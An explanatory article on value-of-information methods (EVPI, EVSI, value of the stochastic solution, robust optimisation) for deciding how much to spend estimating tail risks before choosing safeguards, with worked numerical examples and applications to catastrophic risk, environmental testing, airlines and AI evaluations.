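# How much effort to spend on estimating tail risks before choosing safeguards

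## What is the choice between estimating a risk and guarding against it?

A tail risk is the risk of a rare and very harmful outcome, one at the far end (the "tail") of the range of possible outcomes. Examples include a storm surge that overtops a sea wall, the meltdown of a reactor core, and the use of an AI model to help build a biological weapon. People responsible for these risks adopt safeguards, which are measures that make a failure less likely or less harmful, such as a dike or a filter on an AI model's outputs. Decision analysis and operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocating resources, offer methods for choosing a safeguard when nobody knows exactly how likely the failure is.

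An operator has to decide which safeguard to buy, if any. It also has to decide how much time and money to spend estimating the risk before choosing, a decision that usually comes earlier and gets less attention. The operator can pay for years of measurement and modelling and then choose based on the result, or it can act now on a rough average or a pessimistic bound. Estimation costs money, and while it goes on the operator either runs without the safeguard or does not run at all. If the operator acts early, the safeguard may turn out to be unnecessary or the wrong one.

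In AI policy, this problem is called the "evidence dilemma". According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report says several AI companies faced a similar choice in 2025, when tests before release could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards without settling the question first.

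*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for AI systems of very general ability, acknowledges that early measures rest on little evidence and are therefore more likely to backfire. It still rejects waiting for proof where the harm would be severe. For some other risks, it defers action until there is more evidence about the capabilities that would make them real, and it relies on parallel safety research to reveal them in time. Deferral has little downside if that research gives warning before the harm occurs, but a very large one if it doesn't.

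### Expected cost and a worked example

Most methods for making these choices start from two ideas in elementary statistics, probability distributions and expected value. A probability distribution lists the values an unknown quantity might take and the probability of each, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The expected value is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. If a machine breaks down in one year out of ten and each repair costs $1,000, the expected cost of repairs is $100 a year, although the actual cost in any year is either $0 or $1,000. Expected cost is a long-run average, which for a rare disaster can mean an average over several centuries.

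Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the simplest rule for using a probability estimate. A user of weather forecasts stands to lose an amount L if bad weather comes and can pay an amount C to avoid the loss. The expected loss is the probability of bad weather, p, multiplied by L, so paying is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. Palmer and Richardson acknowledge that the rule requires a number for L even when the loss includes human suffering.

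Now suppose that a failure at a facility would cost its operator $10bn. For $20m a year, the operator can buy a safeguard that cuts the yearly probability of failure, p, by 80%. The operator does not know p, but on its evidence there is an 80% chance that p is 0.01% (one failure in 10,000 years) and a 20% chance that p is 1% (one in 100). This could happen if engineers had two rival accounts of how the facility might fail and thought one four times as likely to be right as the other. The average of p is 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.208%, or about one failure in 480 years.

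The safeguard removes 80% of the expected loss, so it saves 0.8 × p × $10bn. It pays for itself when that saving exceeds $20m, which gives a break-even probability:

p = $20m / (0.8 × $10bn) = 0.25%

This is Palmer and Richardson's C/L, adjusted for a safeguard that only partly works. The adjustment changes the decision here, because the imperfect safeguard breaks even just above the operator's average of 0.208%, while a perfect one at the same price would break even at 0.2% and be worth buying.

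| Yearly probability of failure | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1m | $20.2m | Do not buy |
| 1% | $100m | $40m | Buy |
| 0.208% (the average) | $20.8m | $24.16m | Do not buy |

An operator that acts on the average does not buy the safeguard, because its expected cost is $20.8m without it and $24.16m with it. An operator that guards against the worse of the two values does buy it, because if p is 1% the safeguard reduces the expected cost from $100m to $40m. Both operators have the same evidence and calculate correctly, but the first gives the 1% figure a fifth of the weight and the second gives it all the weight.

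The effort spent on estimating p matters because of this disagreement. Under either rule, the operator would keep its $20m if it knew that p was 0.01% and buy the safeguard if it knew that p was 1%. A study that settled which value was right could therefore change what gets built. Analysts call the expected gain from learning something before deciding the value of information. If the two candidate values had been 0.01% and 0.2%, both would have been below the break-even point, and the operator would have declined under either rule. A study that only chose between those two values could not have earned back its cost.

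The average is also close to the 0.25% threshold, and would reach it if the chance of the worse value were about 24.2% instead of 20%. Few expert panels could defend a distinction that fine, so an operator that declines the safeguard based on the average alone is relying on precision that its evidence probably lacks.

### Why the average is enough for a decision made now

A cost-minimiser that must decide today, with no chance to learn more, needs only the average of p and can ignore the rest of its distribution. This is because expected cost is linear in p. Each extra hundredth of a percentage point adds $1m to the expected cost without the safeguard and $0.2m with it, whatever the value of p. Averaging the expected costs over the two possible values of p therefore gives the same answer as calculating the expected cost at the average p.

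Howard (1988) made the general argument in *Uncertainty about Probability*, using nuclear power plant failures as his example. He treated uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive number", which one would adopt as the probability if one knew it. Logical consistency then requires a decision-maker without further information to use the mean of that number's distribution. Howard was arguing against a suggestion to use the median, the value with half the probability on either side. In the operator's case, the median is 0.01%, which would put the expected yearly loss at $1m instead of the correct $20.8m. If the chance of the worse value rose to 25%, the mean would rise to about 0.26%, enough to justify the purchase, but the median would stay at 0.01%. For tail risks, most of the expected loss often comes from the less likely account of the world, and using the median can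 leave out nearly all of that loss.

The same reasoning applies to a risk-averse operator. If it regards one loss of $10bn as worse than 500 losses of $20m, it should assign the failure a higher cost, which lowers the break-even probability, but the expected cost is still linear in p. The reasoning fails when a decision depends on more than one failure. Howard showed that the probability of a given number of failures in several similar trials depends on features of the distribution besides its average, including its spread. Suppose that the operator has two identical facilities with the same unknown p, which otherwise fail independently. Squaring the average gives a chance of about 0.0004% that both fail in the same year. The correct method, squaring each possible value of p and then averaging, gives 0.002%, more than four times as much. Learning that one facility has failed also raises the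 estimate for the other from 0.208% to about 0.96%, because the failure is strong evidence that the pessimistic account was right. In Howard's numerical example for nuclear power, one plant's failure can likewise significantly raise the probability that an analyst must assign to the failure of a second.

A more basic objection is that the 80% and the 20% may themselves be guesses, and any error in them carries over into the average. Much of the difference between the main decision methods is in how heavily each relies on such weights.

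### Four ways to decide

In a **mean-value decision**, the decision-maker replaces every uncertain quantity with its average and makes the choice that would be best if the averages were certain. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only one estimate per quantity. According to Delage, Arroyo and Ye (2013), in *The Value of Stochastic Modeling in Two-Stage Stochastic Programs*, many airlines sign contracts for aircraft 10 to 20 years ahead on the basis of a single scenario. The method goes wrong where costs are not linear. In an example from the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, a gas company can store fuel for a winter that is equally likely to be normal, cold or very cold, with demand of 100, 150 or 180 units respectively. If it plans for the average, it stores 143.33 units and has an expected cost of $1,479.44. If it weighs all three winters, it stores only 100 units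 and its expected cost falls to $1,400. Each unit beyond the hundredth costs $6 to buy and store but saves only $4.50 on average, since a normal winter leaves it unused. Censor and Zenios (1997) warn in *Parallel Optimization* that a plan built on averages can be nonsensical because the average may be a value that never occurs, like the demand of 143.33 units in this example. They accept the shortcut where the uncertainty is small or has little effect on the system.

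A **full probabilistic model** gives a probability to every outcome that matters, including the rare ones, and the decision-maker chooses the action with the best expected result. Mathematicians call this calculation a stochastic program. It needs far more data than the other three methods, because it takes the whole distribution as known. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that this assumption is often unrealistic and that the chosen action can be sensitive to errors in the distribution. The computation also tends to grow exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities. Delage and colleagues add that an accurate model may be impossible to build, because people can know that something might happen without knowing how probable it is.

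Estimating a risk can be worth the effort when data are plentiful. Palmer and Richardson compared a single high-resolution forecast of summer rain over Europe in 2014 with an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread yields probabilities. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss it would prevent. For users with very low or very high ratios, the single forecast was worth less than knowing only how often such rain falls. Tail risks typically have low ratios because the precaution costs far less than the disaster. But forecasters can check rain predictions within a season, which nobody can do for an event expected once in 480 years.

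For the single facility in the example, the cost is linear in p, so the average value of p leads to the same choice as a full model of the uncertainty about p. More detail about that uncertainty helps the operator only if it moves the average across 0.25%.

In **distributionally robust optimisation (DRO)**, the decision-maker names a set of distributions that the evidence leaves possible, called the ambiguity set, and picks the action with the best expected result under the worst distribution in it. DRO uses whatever partial knowledge of the probabilities is available, which places it between the full model and robust optimisation, an older method that uses no probabilities. Robust optimisation needs only the range of values that a quantity might take and guards against the worst of them, so it can be too cautious for practical use, as Kuhn and colleagues note. They trace DRO to Herbert Scarf,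 who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance (a measure of spread) of demand are known. The operator's choice depends on the largest chance of the 1% figure that the set allows. If that chance is above about 24.2%, the operator buys. If the set includes every possible split of probability between the two values, DRO amounts to guarding against the worse one. DRO needs less data than a full model, but somebody still has to justify which distributions the set includes.

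**Deep-uncertainty methods** are for cases where no probability distribution, or agreed set of distributions, is available. Disaster Risk Gateway's glossary entry *(Deep) Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how a system works, what surrounds it, or which outcomes matter and how much. The methods require a broad set of plausible futures and some measures of success. In Robust Decision Making, the best known of these methods in climate and disaster planning, analysts test each option against many such futures and look for one that performs acceptably across them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes its suitability for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, as largely untested. The same paper judges cost-benefit analysis to be poorly suited to safety-critical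 settings with high uncertainty, partly because it struggles with harms that cannot be quantified.

To apply such a test, the operator first sets aside the 80% and the 20%. If p is 0.01%, buying the safeguard leaves the operator $19.2m a year worse off than not buying it, while if p is 1%, not buying it leaves the operator $60m a year worse off. An operator that trusts no odds can still compare those two mistakes, and many would buy the safeguard to avoid the larger one.

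## What is a better estimate worth before a safeguard is chosen?

The operator can also use its two possible mistakes to work out the most it should pay to find out which account of the facility is right. Declining the safeguard, as the average implies it should, is the right choice if p is 0.01%, but is $60m a year worse than adopting it if p is 1%. The operator gives the 1% figure a 20% chance, so its expected loss from deciding now is 0.2 × $60m = $12m a year. Learning p exactly would remove that loss and bring no other benefit, so no study of p is worth more than $12m a year to this operator.

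Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the general method at Harvard Business School, for managers who could pay for an experiment before making a decision. Ronald Howard, whose argument about uncertain probabilities appears above, took up the subject in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*. The $12m is what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the **expected value of perfect information (EVPI)**. In terms of cost, the formula is:

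EVPI = minₐ E[C(a, p)] − E[minₐ C(a, p)]

Here C(a, p) is the expected cost of action a when the yearly probability of failure is p. E takes the average over the operator's beliefs about p, and minₐ picks the action with the lowest cost. On the left of the minus sign, the operator averages over p and then chooses one action, which costs $20.8m. On the right, it learns p before choosing, so it pays $1m if p is 0.01% and $40m if p is 1%, an average of 0.8 × $1m + 0.2 × $40m = $8.8m. The difference is the same $12m, because EVPI always equals the expected regret of the best action available now. (Regret is the gap between the result of the action taken and the result of the best one. Raiffa and Schlaifer call it opportunity loss.)

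They suggest starting with this figure because it is much easier to calculate than the value of any real study, and it rules out every study that costs more. The subtraction assumes that the cost of a study and the loss from a bad decision can be added in the same unit, which need not be money. In one of their examples, a clinic director testing a new drug counts everything in patients cured, including the patients who do worse because the trial went on longer.

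### Information that cannot change the decision

EVPI is zero if the operator would take the same action after every possible finding, as in the earlier case where both candidate values of p lay below the break-even point. A study can remove nearly all the uncertainty about p and still be worth nothing, because uncertainty costs the operator money only when it leads to the wrong action.

A value of zero applies only to the decisions in the calculation. Knowing p might also help the operator choose its insurance or design its next facility, and an analyst who leaves those decisions out will undervalue the study. Raiffa and Schlaifer use the word "decision" broadly enough to include a scientist's choice between accepting a theory and reserving judgement. Analysts should therefore list the decisions first. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to testing AI models, recommends specifying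 which decisions depend on an evaluation before anyone builds it. One of its questions is whether the decision-maker will rely on the evaluation alone when deciding whether to allow a model's release.

Some research on catastrophes is not done to inform a particular decision. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, decision-makers commission many ordinary risk analyses because they value the input, while people often study global catastrophes out of intrinsic concern. Someone may still use the resulting estimates later, but their value is harder to calculate. The paper also notes that some decisions are clear without numbers, and that quantification matters more when there are trade-offs to weigh or scarce resources to divide.

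### How the price of the safeguard changes the value

A study's value depends on the safeguard's yearly price as well as the operator's beliefs about p. The table holds those beliefs fixed and varies only the price.

| Yearly price of the safeguard | Choice without a study | EVPI per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5m | Buy | $0 |
| $1m | Buy | $0.16m |
| $10m | Buy | $7.36m |
| $16.64m | Either | $12.67m |
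| $20m | Do not buy | $12m |
| $50m | Do not buy | $6m |
| $200m | Do not buy | $0 |

If the safeguard costs $1m, the operator buys it without a study. This is a mistake only if p is 0.01%, when the safeguard saves $0.8m, or $0.2m less than it costs. There is an 80% chance of that, so the EVPI is 0.8 × $0.2m = $0.16m. At $200m, the safeguard would cost more than it saves even if p is 1%, so no finding could justify buying it. EVPI is highest when the safeguard costs $16.64m, because buying and declining then have the same expected cost, and it falls as the price moves away from that in either direction.

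Information is therefore worth most near the break-even point and little where the safeguard is cheap. An operator that buys the safeguard at once can waste at most its price, which happens if the safeguard turns out to be useless. So EVPI cannot exceed that price, and a study of p that costs more than the safeguard is a bad purchase whatever the operator believes about p. The price must include side effects, such as the legitimate requests that a filter on an AI model would block. This limit applies only to a choice between buying one safeguard and buying none. A study that helped the operator choose between two expensive designs could be worth more than either of these figures.

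### What an imperfect study is worth

Real studies make errors. Suppose that engineers can examine the facility and report either an alarm or an all-clear. If p is 1%, they raise the alarm 90% of the time. If p is 0.01%, they raise a false alarm 20% of the time. The **expected value of sample information (EVSI)** is the value of a particular imperfect study like this one:

EVSI = minₐ E[C(a, p)] − E_z[minₐ E[C(a, p) | z]]

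Here z is the study's result, and the vertical bar means "given". For each result it might receive, the operator updates its beliefs about p and chooses the best action. It then averages the costs over the possible results.

The chance of an alarm is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%. After an alarm, the chance that p is 1% rises from 20% to 0.18 / 0.34, or about 53%. This is well above the 24.2% at which the safeguard starts to pay, so the operator buys it and has an expected cost of $30.7m. After an all-clear, the chance falls to about 3%, so the operator declines it and has an expected cost of $4m. The average over both results is 0.34 × $30.7m + 0.66 × $4m, or about $13.1m. Deciding now has an expected cost of $20.8m, so the study is worth about $7.7m a year.

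Errors reduce the study's value by more than a third from the $12m that perfect information would be worth. False alarms account for most of that loss because the operator thinks the low value of p is four times as likely as the high one. If the engineers raised false alarms 40% of the time, the study would be worth $4.7m. At about 70% it would be worth nothing, even though they would still catch nine in ten dangerous facilities, because an alarm would no longer be enough to justify the safeguard.

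Raiffa and Schlaifer also show how to value further research. The EVPI left after a study is, on average, the original EVPI minus the study's EVSI, or about $4.3m here. The actual amount depends heavily on what the study finds. After an all-clear, a second study could be worth at most $1.8m a year. After an alarm, it could be worth up to $9m, because there is still a 47% chance that the operator is about to buy a safeguard it does not need.

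All this requires knowing the study's error rates before it begins. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a related demand of AI developers who test models by attacking them, and gives a formula for working out in advance which claims an evaluation could support. Error rates are hard to establish for tail risks because engineers have few facilities with a known p on which to check their methods.

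### The cost of delay

The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state a basic theorem of expected utility, which is that waiting for free evidence is strictly better than deciding now if the evidence might change the decision. A study that takes time is rarely free, even if the engineers charge nothing. The value of $7.7m a year assumes that the operator has the result on the first day.

Suppose instead that the product lasts one year and the study takes six months. The operator runs without the safeguard during the study, as it would have done anyway, and can use the result only in the second half of the year. If it can rent the safeguard for those six months at half price, the study is worth half as much, or about $3.9m. If it must pay the full $20m, the study is worth less than $0.5m, because even a correct alarm leaves little time to recover the price. For a facility that will run for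 20 years and rents its safeguard, the six-month delay reduces the study's value by only a fortieth. A long study is therefore much easier to justify for a dike than for software that its maker will replace within a year.

The operator could also install the safeguard while the study runs. Renting it for six months would raise the operator's expected cost from $10.4m to about $12.1m and reduce the net gain from the study to about $2.2m. An operator that only minimised expected cost would not pay the extra $1.7m or so. But that premium is small compared with the $30m the safeguard would save over those six months if p is 1%, although the safeguard would waste $9.6m if p is 0.01%. An operator that thought there was more than a 24.2% chance that p is 1% would want the safeguard anyway, and would lose nothing by using it during the study. The AI companies that added safeguards to new models in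 2025 before settling the question about biological weapons did something similar.

Interim protection makes sense only if the operator can later stop paying for it. If the operator pays the full price up front and the safeguard then costs nothing to run, the operator will keep it whichever result the study produces, so the study can't improve the decision.

Shutting the facility during the study would avoid $10.4m of expected loss. On expected cost alone, shutting it is better than running it unprotected only if it earns less than $20.8m a year. A facility that earned so little would not be worth running at its average risk, even without a study.

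Analysts have often left time out of these calculations. In a presentation on the value of information in toxicology, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) listed eight papers from 1986 to 2016 and noted that none included a time dimension.

### Applications to catastrophic and environmental risks

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the method to global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could severely harm or destroy civilisation. An ordinary EVPI calculation needs a cost for the catastrophe, and Barrett found published estimates of the value of preventing one that ranged from $10bn to infinity. He avoided choosing among them by measuring cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar spent. His formula gives the most that a funder could pay for research before the best option after research, with the research bill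 included, became no more cost-effective than the best option before it:

Value of research = E[cost before × (risk reduction after / risk reduction before) − cost after]

"Before" and "after" refer to the option that looks best before and after the research. Suppose the best option at first removes one unit of risk for $10m, and the research leads the funder to one that removes three units for $20m. The research is then worth up to $10m, because at that price the funder would spend $30m in total to remove three units, which is $10m a unit, the same as the first option.

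Barrett compared a $7.5bn, 30-year programme to track and redirect asteroids with a $1,800bn stockpile that would feed all of humanity for a year. He ran 10,000 simulations, using wide ranges for the risks and for how well each measure would work. When he counted only asteroids and comets, redirection was almost certain to be more cost-effective, and perfect information was worth $400m. When he added nuclear war, which a food stockpile would also help people survive, stockpiling had an 80% chance of being the better choice, and the value of perfect information rose to $2bn. An analyst who studied only impacts from space would therefore have recommended redirection instead of stockpiling and put a lower value on further research.

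Barrett describes the inputs as notional, so the $2bn is an illustration, not a budget. His measure also differs from standard EVPI because, as he points out, research can have a positive value under his formula even when the best option is expected to stay the same, which Raiffa and Schlaifer's definition rules out. The model classifies an event as either a global catastrophe or not, and it does not explicitly represent when research ends or protection begins.

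Environmental health has a longer record, though much of it is also illustrative. Yokota and Thompson (2004), in *Value of Information Analysis in Environmental Health Risk Management Decisions*, reviewed the published applications in that field and called them "largely demonstrative". They identified the main barrier as the difficulty of solving problems whose uncertain inputs can take any value in a range. The operator's example has only two values of p and two study results. With a continuous range, an analyst must update the beliefs and find the best action for every result the study might produce. According to the EPA presentation, applications to real problems in toxicology were still lacking nearly two decades later.

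In December 2000, the EPA asked manufacturers to pay voluntarily for safety tests on 23 chemicals to which children might be exposed. The tests were arranged in tiers, so someone had to decide after each tier whether to go on to the next. Yokota, Gray and colleagues (2004), in *Tiered Chemical Testing*, treated this as a value-of-information problem, in which a further tier is justified only if it can improve what the regulator does about the chemical.

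### Applications to AI evaluations

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply this theory to an AI system that conducts job interviews by voice and video. They study everyday reliability, not catastrophic failures, but their first result also applies to tail risks. If a company cannot adjust its repairs in response to what an evaluation finds, the evaluation has no gross value and the company loses what it spent on it. A company therefore needs to know what it can repair before it sets its evaluation budget.

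The company's records show that human reviewers scored 2,611 interviews between March and August 2026, and findings arrived about every two weeks. Engineers made only three relevant changes to the live system in that time, and no entry in the change log cited an evaluation finding. Zhang and Esposito suggest that repairs were scarcer than information, although they note that a policy of bundling changes would produce the same pattern. They do not estimate the value of the evaluations because every part of the live system was evaluated, which left no unevaluated part for comparison.

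Their model also covers information that goes out of date. When sampling error is small, the best interval between evaluations is:

interval = √(2 × cost of one evaluation / (weight on losses × rate of drift))

The best interval between evaluations is shorter when the system drifts faster or losses are larger, and longer when evaluations are more expensive. Zhang and Esposito lacked the cost figures to calculate it for this company. They estimated that, after about five weeks without an evaluation, uncertainty about the system's reliability would be as large as the biggest change they had seen after an update. This estimate is rough, with a range of one to 21 weeks. If evidence about dangerous abilities went out of date at a similar rate, a six-month study would describe a system that no longer existed in that form.

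*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) gives AI models a version of the operator's problem. A prompt puts the model in charge of a deployment decision and states how many points it gains if the project succeeds and loses if it fails after launch, with zero points for delay or cancellation. The prompt also gives the probability that a safety report contains issues that need action, and the model chooses whether to inspect the report first. If we assume that an unfixed issue always causes a failure and that the only remedy is to cancel, then by the EVPI formula the report is worth either the probability of an issue times the points lost from failure or the probability of no issue times the points gained from success, whichever is smaller. A model that weighs evidence by its effect on the decision should inspect the report whenever doing so loses fewer points than that.

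### The need for a prior

The main objection to the method is that it seems circular. To calculate what a study of the tail is worth, the operator needs a prior, meaning a probability distribution for p before the study. But if the operator had a prior that everyone trusted, it would have much less reason to commission the study.

Raiffa and Schlaifer accept the premise. They write that answers about whether to sample at all, and how much, "must always depend critically on the prior distribution". They also show how much the prior can matter when an event has never happened, by deriving estimates from three different priors. For 100 failure-free years, their formulas give the following averages for p:

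- 0.98%, if every value of p was equally likely at first
- 0.01%, if nearly all the weight was on values close to zero or 100%
- 0.0004%, if there was substantial weight on failure being impossible

The operator's break-even point is 0.25%, so on the same evidence it would buy the safeguard under the first prior but not under the other two. Raiffa and Schlaifer conclude that the decision-maker has to adopt a prior that reflects its best judgement, even if it would like more evidence. Refusing to state a prior does not avoid the problem, because the operator must still decide whether to commission the study.

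A better reply is to repeat the calculation with different priors and see whether the decision about the study changes. The next table does this for the operator, assuming again that the safeguard costs $20m and that there is no delay.

| Chance that p is 1% | Choice without a study | EVPI per year | EVSI per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do not buy | $3.0m | $0 |
| 10% | Do not buy | $6.0m | $1.9m |
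| 20% | Do not buy | $12.0m | $7.7m |
| 24.2% | Either | $14.5m | $10.2m |
| 40% | Buy | $11.5m | $6.8m |
| 60% | Buy | $7.7m | $2.5m |
| 80% | Buy | $3.8m | $0 |

If the study costs $1m a year, it is worth commissioning for anyone who puts the chance that the 1% figure is right between about 9% and 67%. People who disagree strongly about the risk, and about whether to buy the safeguard today, can therefore still agree to pay for the study. People outside that range would not agree. For example, someone who gives the pessimistic account a 5% chance would not buy the safeguard even after an alarm, so the study is worthless to them. When views on a tail risk are that far apart, the calculation does not resolve the disagreement, because people will then disagree about whether to pay for the study.

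Bounds depend less on the prior. With these two values of p, EVPI is at most about $14.5m a year whatever weights the operator gives them, so the operator can reject a more expensive study without settling the weights. Some bounds based on regret need no prior. For global catastrophic risks, Barrett similarly recommends starting with rough ranges for many risks and measures, then using value-of-information calculations to decide where more detail would help.

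Neither reply fully protects against a possibility the operator has left out. Suppose a third account of the facility puts p at 10%, and the operator moves 1% of its weight to that account from the most optimistic one. The average of p rises to about 0.31%, which is above the break-even point, so the operator should now buy the safeguard. EVPI rises to about $15.2m, which is more than the supposed maximum of $14.5m but still less than the safeguard's $20m price.

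## Can one tell whether a full model will pay before building it?

A planner who has only averages can act on them, or can first pay for a full probabilistic model. The **value of the stochastic solution (VSS)** is the expected loss from acting on the averages:

VSS = expected cost of the mean-value decision − expected cost of the best decision

Both costs are averages over the full distribution. For the gas company in the earlier example, the VSS is $1,479.44 − $1,400 = $79.44. *The Value of the Stochastic Solution in Stochastic Linear Programs with Fixed Recourse* (Birge, 1982) studied the measure for problems with linear costs and constraints. *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming* (Maggioni and Wallace, 2012) describes it as the usual way to judge whether a stochastic model matters.

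The VSS differs from EVPI, the value of learning the uncertain quantity before deciding. With perfect information, the gas company would know which winter was coming, whereas a full model would only let it choose an amount of gas that allows for all three possible winters.

Either value can be large while the other is small. The operator's VSS is zero, because the average of p already leads to its best decision today, but its EVPI is $12m a year. *Securing the Flow* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) found the opposite pattern for a modelled country, loosely based on India, that depends on energy imports through straits such as Hormuz. In the model, a planner decides which of 28 transport links to commit to and how much fuel and fertiliser to stockpile. The planner then learns which of nine disruption scenarios has occurred and routes its shipments.

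| | Operator (per year) | Maritime planner (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the mean-value decision | $20.8m | 59,190 |
| Expected cost of the best decision under the full distribution | $20.8m | 58,402 |
| Expected cost with perfect information | $8.8m | 58,386 |
| VSS | $0 | 787 (1.35%) |
| EVPI | $12m | 16 (0.027%) |

The maritime planner commits to 13 links if it plans for average conditions and 18 if it weighs all nine scenarios. With 18 links, it does almost as well as a planner who knows in advance which scenario will occur. The percentages depend on scenario probabilities that Sharma and Lau chose themselves, including a 75% chance of disruption at Hormuz. When they used 27 or 81 scenarios instead of nine, the VSS was 1.57% and the EVPI stayed below 0.03%. They caution that these comparisons do not show that a stochastic program is better than robust or distributionally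 robust methods.

Sharma and Lau also tested whether a better estimate of one probability would change the plan. In eight versions of the network, they varied the chance of simultaneous disruption at Hormuz and on the Red Sea route from 15% to 40%, while holding the overall chance of disruption on each route fixed. The expected cost changed, but the plan designed for a 30% chance remained the best in all 168 cases. In those cases, more research into the joint probability would have made the planner's budget more accurate without changing the plan. In 144 further cases with different commitment and storage costs, the best plan changed in 12, with a regret of at most 1.17%.

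### Worst-case regret as a cap

The VSS is little help in deciding whether to build a model, because calculating it requires the model. Sharma and Lau could calculate it only because they had assumed nine probabilities and solved the full problem. Shen and Jiang (2025), in *The Value of Stochastic Solutions in Adaptive Decision-Making*, propose a partial remedy for cases where the distribution is uncertain. They calculate the lowest and highest VSS over all distributions within a chosen distance of the one estimated from the data. The gap between the two values shrinks in proportion to that distance.

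Delage, Arroyo and Ye (2014), in *The Value of Stochastic Modeling in Two-Stage Stochastic Programs with Cost Uncertainty*, look for the most that a full model could add. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Use the available data to build an ambiguity set that contains the true distribution with high confidence.
2. Find a candidate decision by a cheap method, such as planning for the average, choosing what would have done best on past data, or DRO.
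3. Calculate the candidate's worst-case regret over the set, and build a full model only if that regret is large enough to justify the cost.

In terms of profit, the worst-case regret of a candidate x is:

R(x) = max_F { maxᵧ E_F[h(y, ξ)] − E_F[h(x, ξ)] }

Here ξ is the uncertain quantity, h is the profit, and F is any distribution in the ambiguity set. For each F, the first term is the expected profit of a planner who knows F and picks the best decision y, and the second is the expected profit of the candidate. R is the largest gap between the two terms over all F.

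Delage and colleagues call R an optimistic estimate of the value of perfect information about F. It assumes that the model would be exactly right and that the true distribution is the one for which a model helps most. If a model would cost more than R, the planner can therefore skip it and use the candidate. A model that would cost less than R may or may not be worth building.

An invented example shows how the cap works. An airline can buy an aircraft that flies only route A and earns $10m a year. For $1m a year more, it can buy one that can fly either route A or route B, and choose between them each year after learning what route B will earn. The airline knows that route B earns between $6m and $14m a year, with an average of $10m, but not how often it earns each amount. If it plans for the average, both routes earn the same, so it sees no reason to pay for flexibility and buys the cheaper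 aircraft.

That choice is most costly if route B earns $14m in half the years and $6m in the other half. The flexible aircraft would then fly route B in good years and route A in bad ones, averaging $12m a year, or $11m after its extra cost. The cheap aircraft's worst-case regret is therefore $1m a year, so a model of how route B's profits vary can't be worth more than that.

Real problems have many uncertain quantities, and Delage and colleagues proved that calculating R exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. They therefore derived an upper bound on R that a computer can find quickly. *Untying the Knot between a Stochastic Program and its Distribution* (Delage, 2011) lists three simplifications behind an early version of this bound: it uses only the average and range of the uncertain quantities, it simplifies the shape of that range, and it assumes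 that a planner who adopts the candidate cannot adapt later decisions to events.

To compute the bound, an analyst first finds the regret at each corner of the simplified range, then finds the flat surface that lies on or above all those regrets and is as low as possible at the average. The bound is the surface's height at the average. With d uncertain quantities there are 2d corners, so the main work is solving about 2d planning problems without uncertainty.

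The bound is never below the exact cap, but it can be well above it. In the aircraft example, the corners are route B profits of $6m and $14m. At $6m, the cheap aircraft is the right choice, so the regret is zero. At $14m, the flexible aircraft earns $13m after its extra cost, which is $3m more than the cheap one, so the regret is $3m. The straight line between these points gives a bound of $1.5m at the average profit of $10m, whereas the exact cap is $1m. The bound is higher because the regret at each corner compares the candidate with an aircraft chosen knowing that year's profits, whereas R compares it with one chosen knowing only the odds. For the same reason, the bound is also an upper limit on EVPI.

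### The airline results

Delage and colleagues applied the bound to three fleet problems. In each, an airline chooses which aircraft to own before it knows the profit from each flight, the cost of renting aircraft or the income from leasing them out. Later it assigns aircraft to flights, rents any it lacks and leases out any it does not need. Regret is given as a share of expected profit, and the solving times come from Delage's 2011 slides.

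| Aircraft types | Flights | Standard deviation of flight profit, as a share of its mean | Worst-case regret of the mean-value decision | Time to solve for the average | Time to solve for 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 4% to 53% | at most 6% | 0.6 seconds | 3 minutes 12 seconds |
| 4 | 240 | 2% to 20% | at most 1% | 1 second | 14 minutes 40 seconds |
| 13 | 535 | 2% to 58% | at most 7% | 5 seconds | 21 hours 2 minutes |

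They conclude that these airlines would waste money by spending more than 7% of their profits on stochastic modelling, and present the results as an argument against building such models.

The caps alone do not support that argument very strongly. For an airline that expects a profit of $500m a year, 7% is $35m a year, which would pay for a lot of modelling. *On a Class of Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Delage, 2011) provides better evidence, with early results for the same three cases. Compared with a full program using 100 scenarios, the mean-value decision lost only 0.02%, 0.002% and 0.003% of profit, although the caps in that version were 6%, 1% and 8%. If the loss were 0.02%, the same airline would gain $100,000 a year from the full program. But these losses depend on the distribution that generated the scenarios, and another distribution in the ambiguity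 set could have produced larger ones.

Listes and Dekker (2002) also studied airline fleets, but found clear benefits from a stochastic approach. Their paper, *A scenario aggregation based approach for determining a robust airline fleet composition*, modelled uncertain passenger demand explicitly. The results may differ partly because uncertainty enters the two models differently. An aircraft cannot carry more passengers than it has seats, so a very busy day does not make up for a quiet one. In Delage and colleagues' model, demand matters only through the profit of each flight, which can rise without limit.

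### When the average is already a robust choice

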